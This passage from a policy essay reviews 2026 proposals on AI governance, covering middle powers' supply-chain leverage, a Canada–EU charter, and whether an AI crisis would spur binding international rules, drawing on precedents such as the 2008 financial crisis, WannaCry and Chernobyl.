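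Supply chains may give middle powers more influence at lower cost. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) compares four futures that differ in how fast AI advances and how far the best models are ahead of cheap ones. In almost all of them, middle powers benefit from controlling something the leading AI powers need, such as chipmaking machines. This control helps most if progress is fast and the gap is wide, because the US government would have the strongest reasons to restrict access. Brookings warns against threatening to use such control, since that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. The two recommendations are hard to reconcile, because leverage protects a country only if others believe it might be used.

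In *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, Tapscott (2026) supports a charter between Canada and the EU that would cover both global AI governance and technological independence. These aims can conflict. A partnership with its own frontier model would have more say in negotiations, but it would also be one more competitor in the race. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey accept that such a partnership would not automatically put safety first.

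### Does progress need a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues think that better summits will not end the deadlock, and that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI disaster makes inaction unacceptable. They don't want a crisis, but they want governments to be ready for one. In their account, a crisis leads to lasting rules when leaders present it as a shared problem, someone has recognized authority to act, institutions already exist to carry out decisions, and the main players' interests align.

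The financial crisis of 2007–08 met these conditions fairly well. It hit all the major economies at once, central banks already had emergency powers, and governments created the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks. Poorer countries had little say in these reforms. The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its cyber defences afterwards, but the attack led to very little international governance. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries mostly acted separately, and members of the World Health Organization did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025.

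Only one of these three crises quickly produced strong international rules, so they are weak evidence that an AI crisis would. The events of 2026 fit the narrower claim that preparation matters. The EU could ban nudification tools within a year of the Grok scandal because it already had a suitable bill. The July hacks led to new proposals but no binding international rule. An AI accident might also unite governments less than a banking crisis does. If an American AI agent damaged a Chinese power grid, the two governments would have different losses and an obvious reason to blame each other.

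Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend drafting treaties in advance, giving AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and agreeing on how to shut down or repair a dangerous model. Part of this has worked before. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, and that September its members adopted conventions on early warning and emergency assistance. A convention on the safety of nuclear power stations followed only in 1994.
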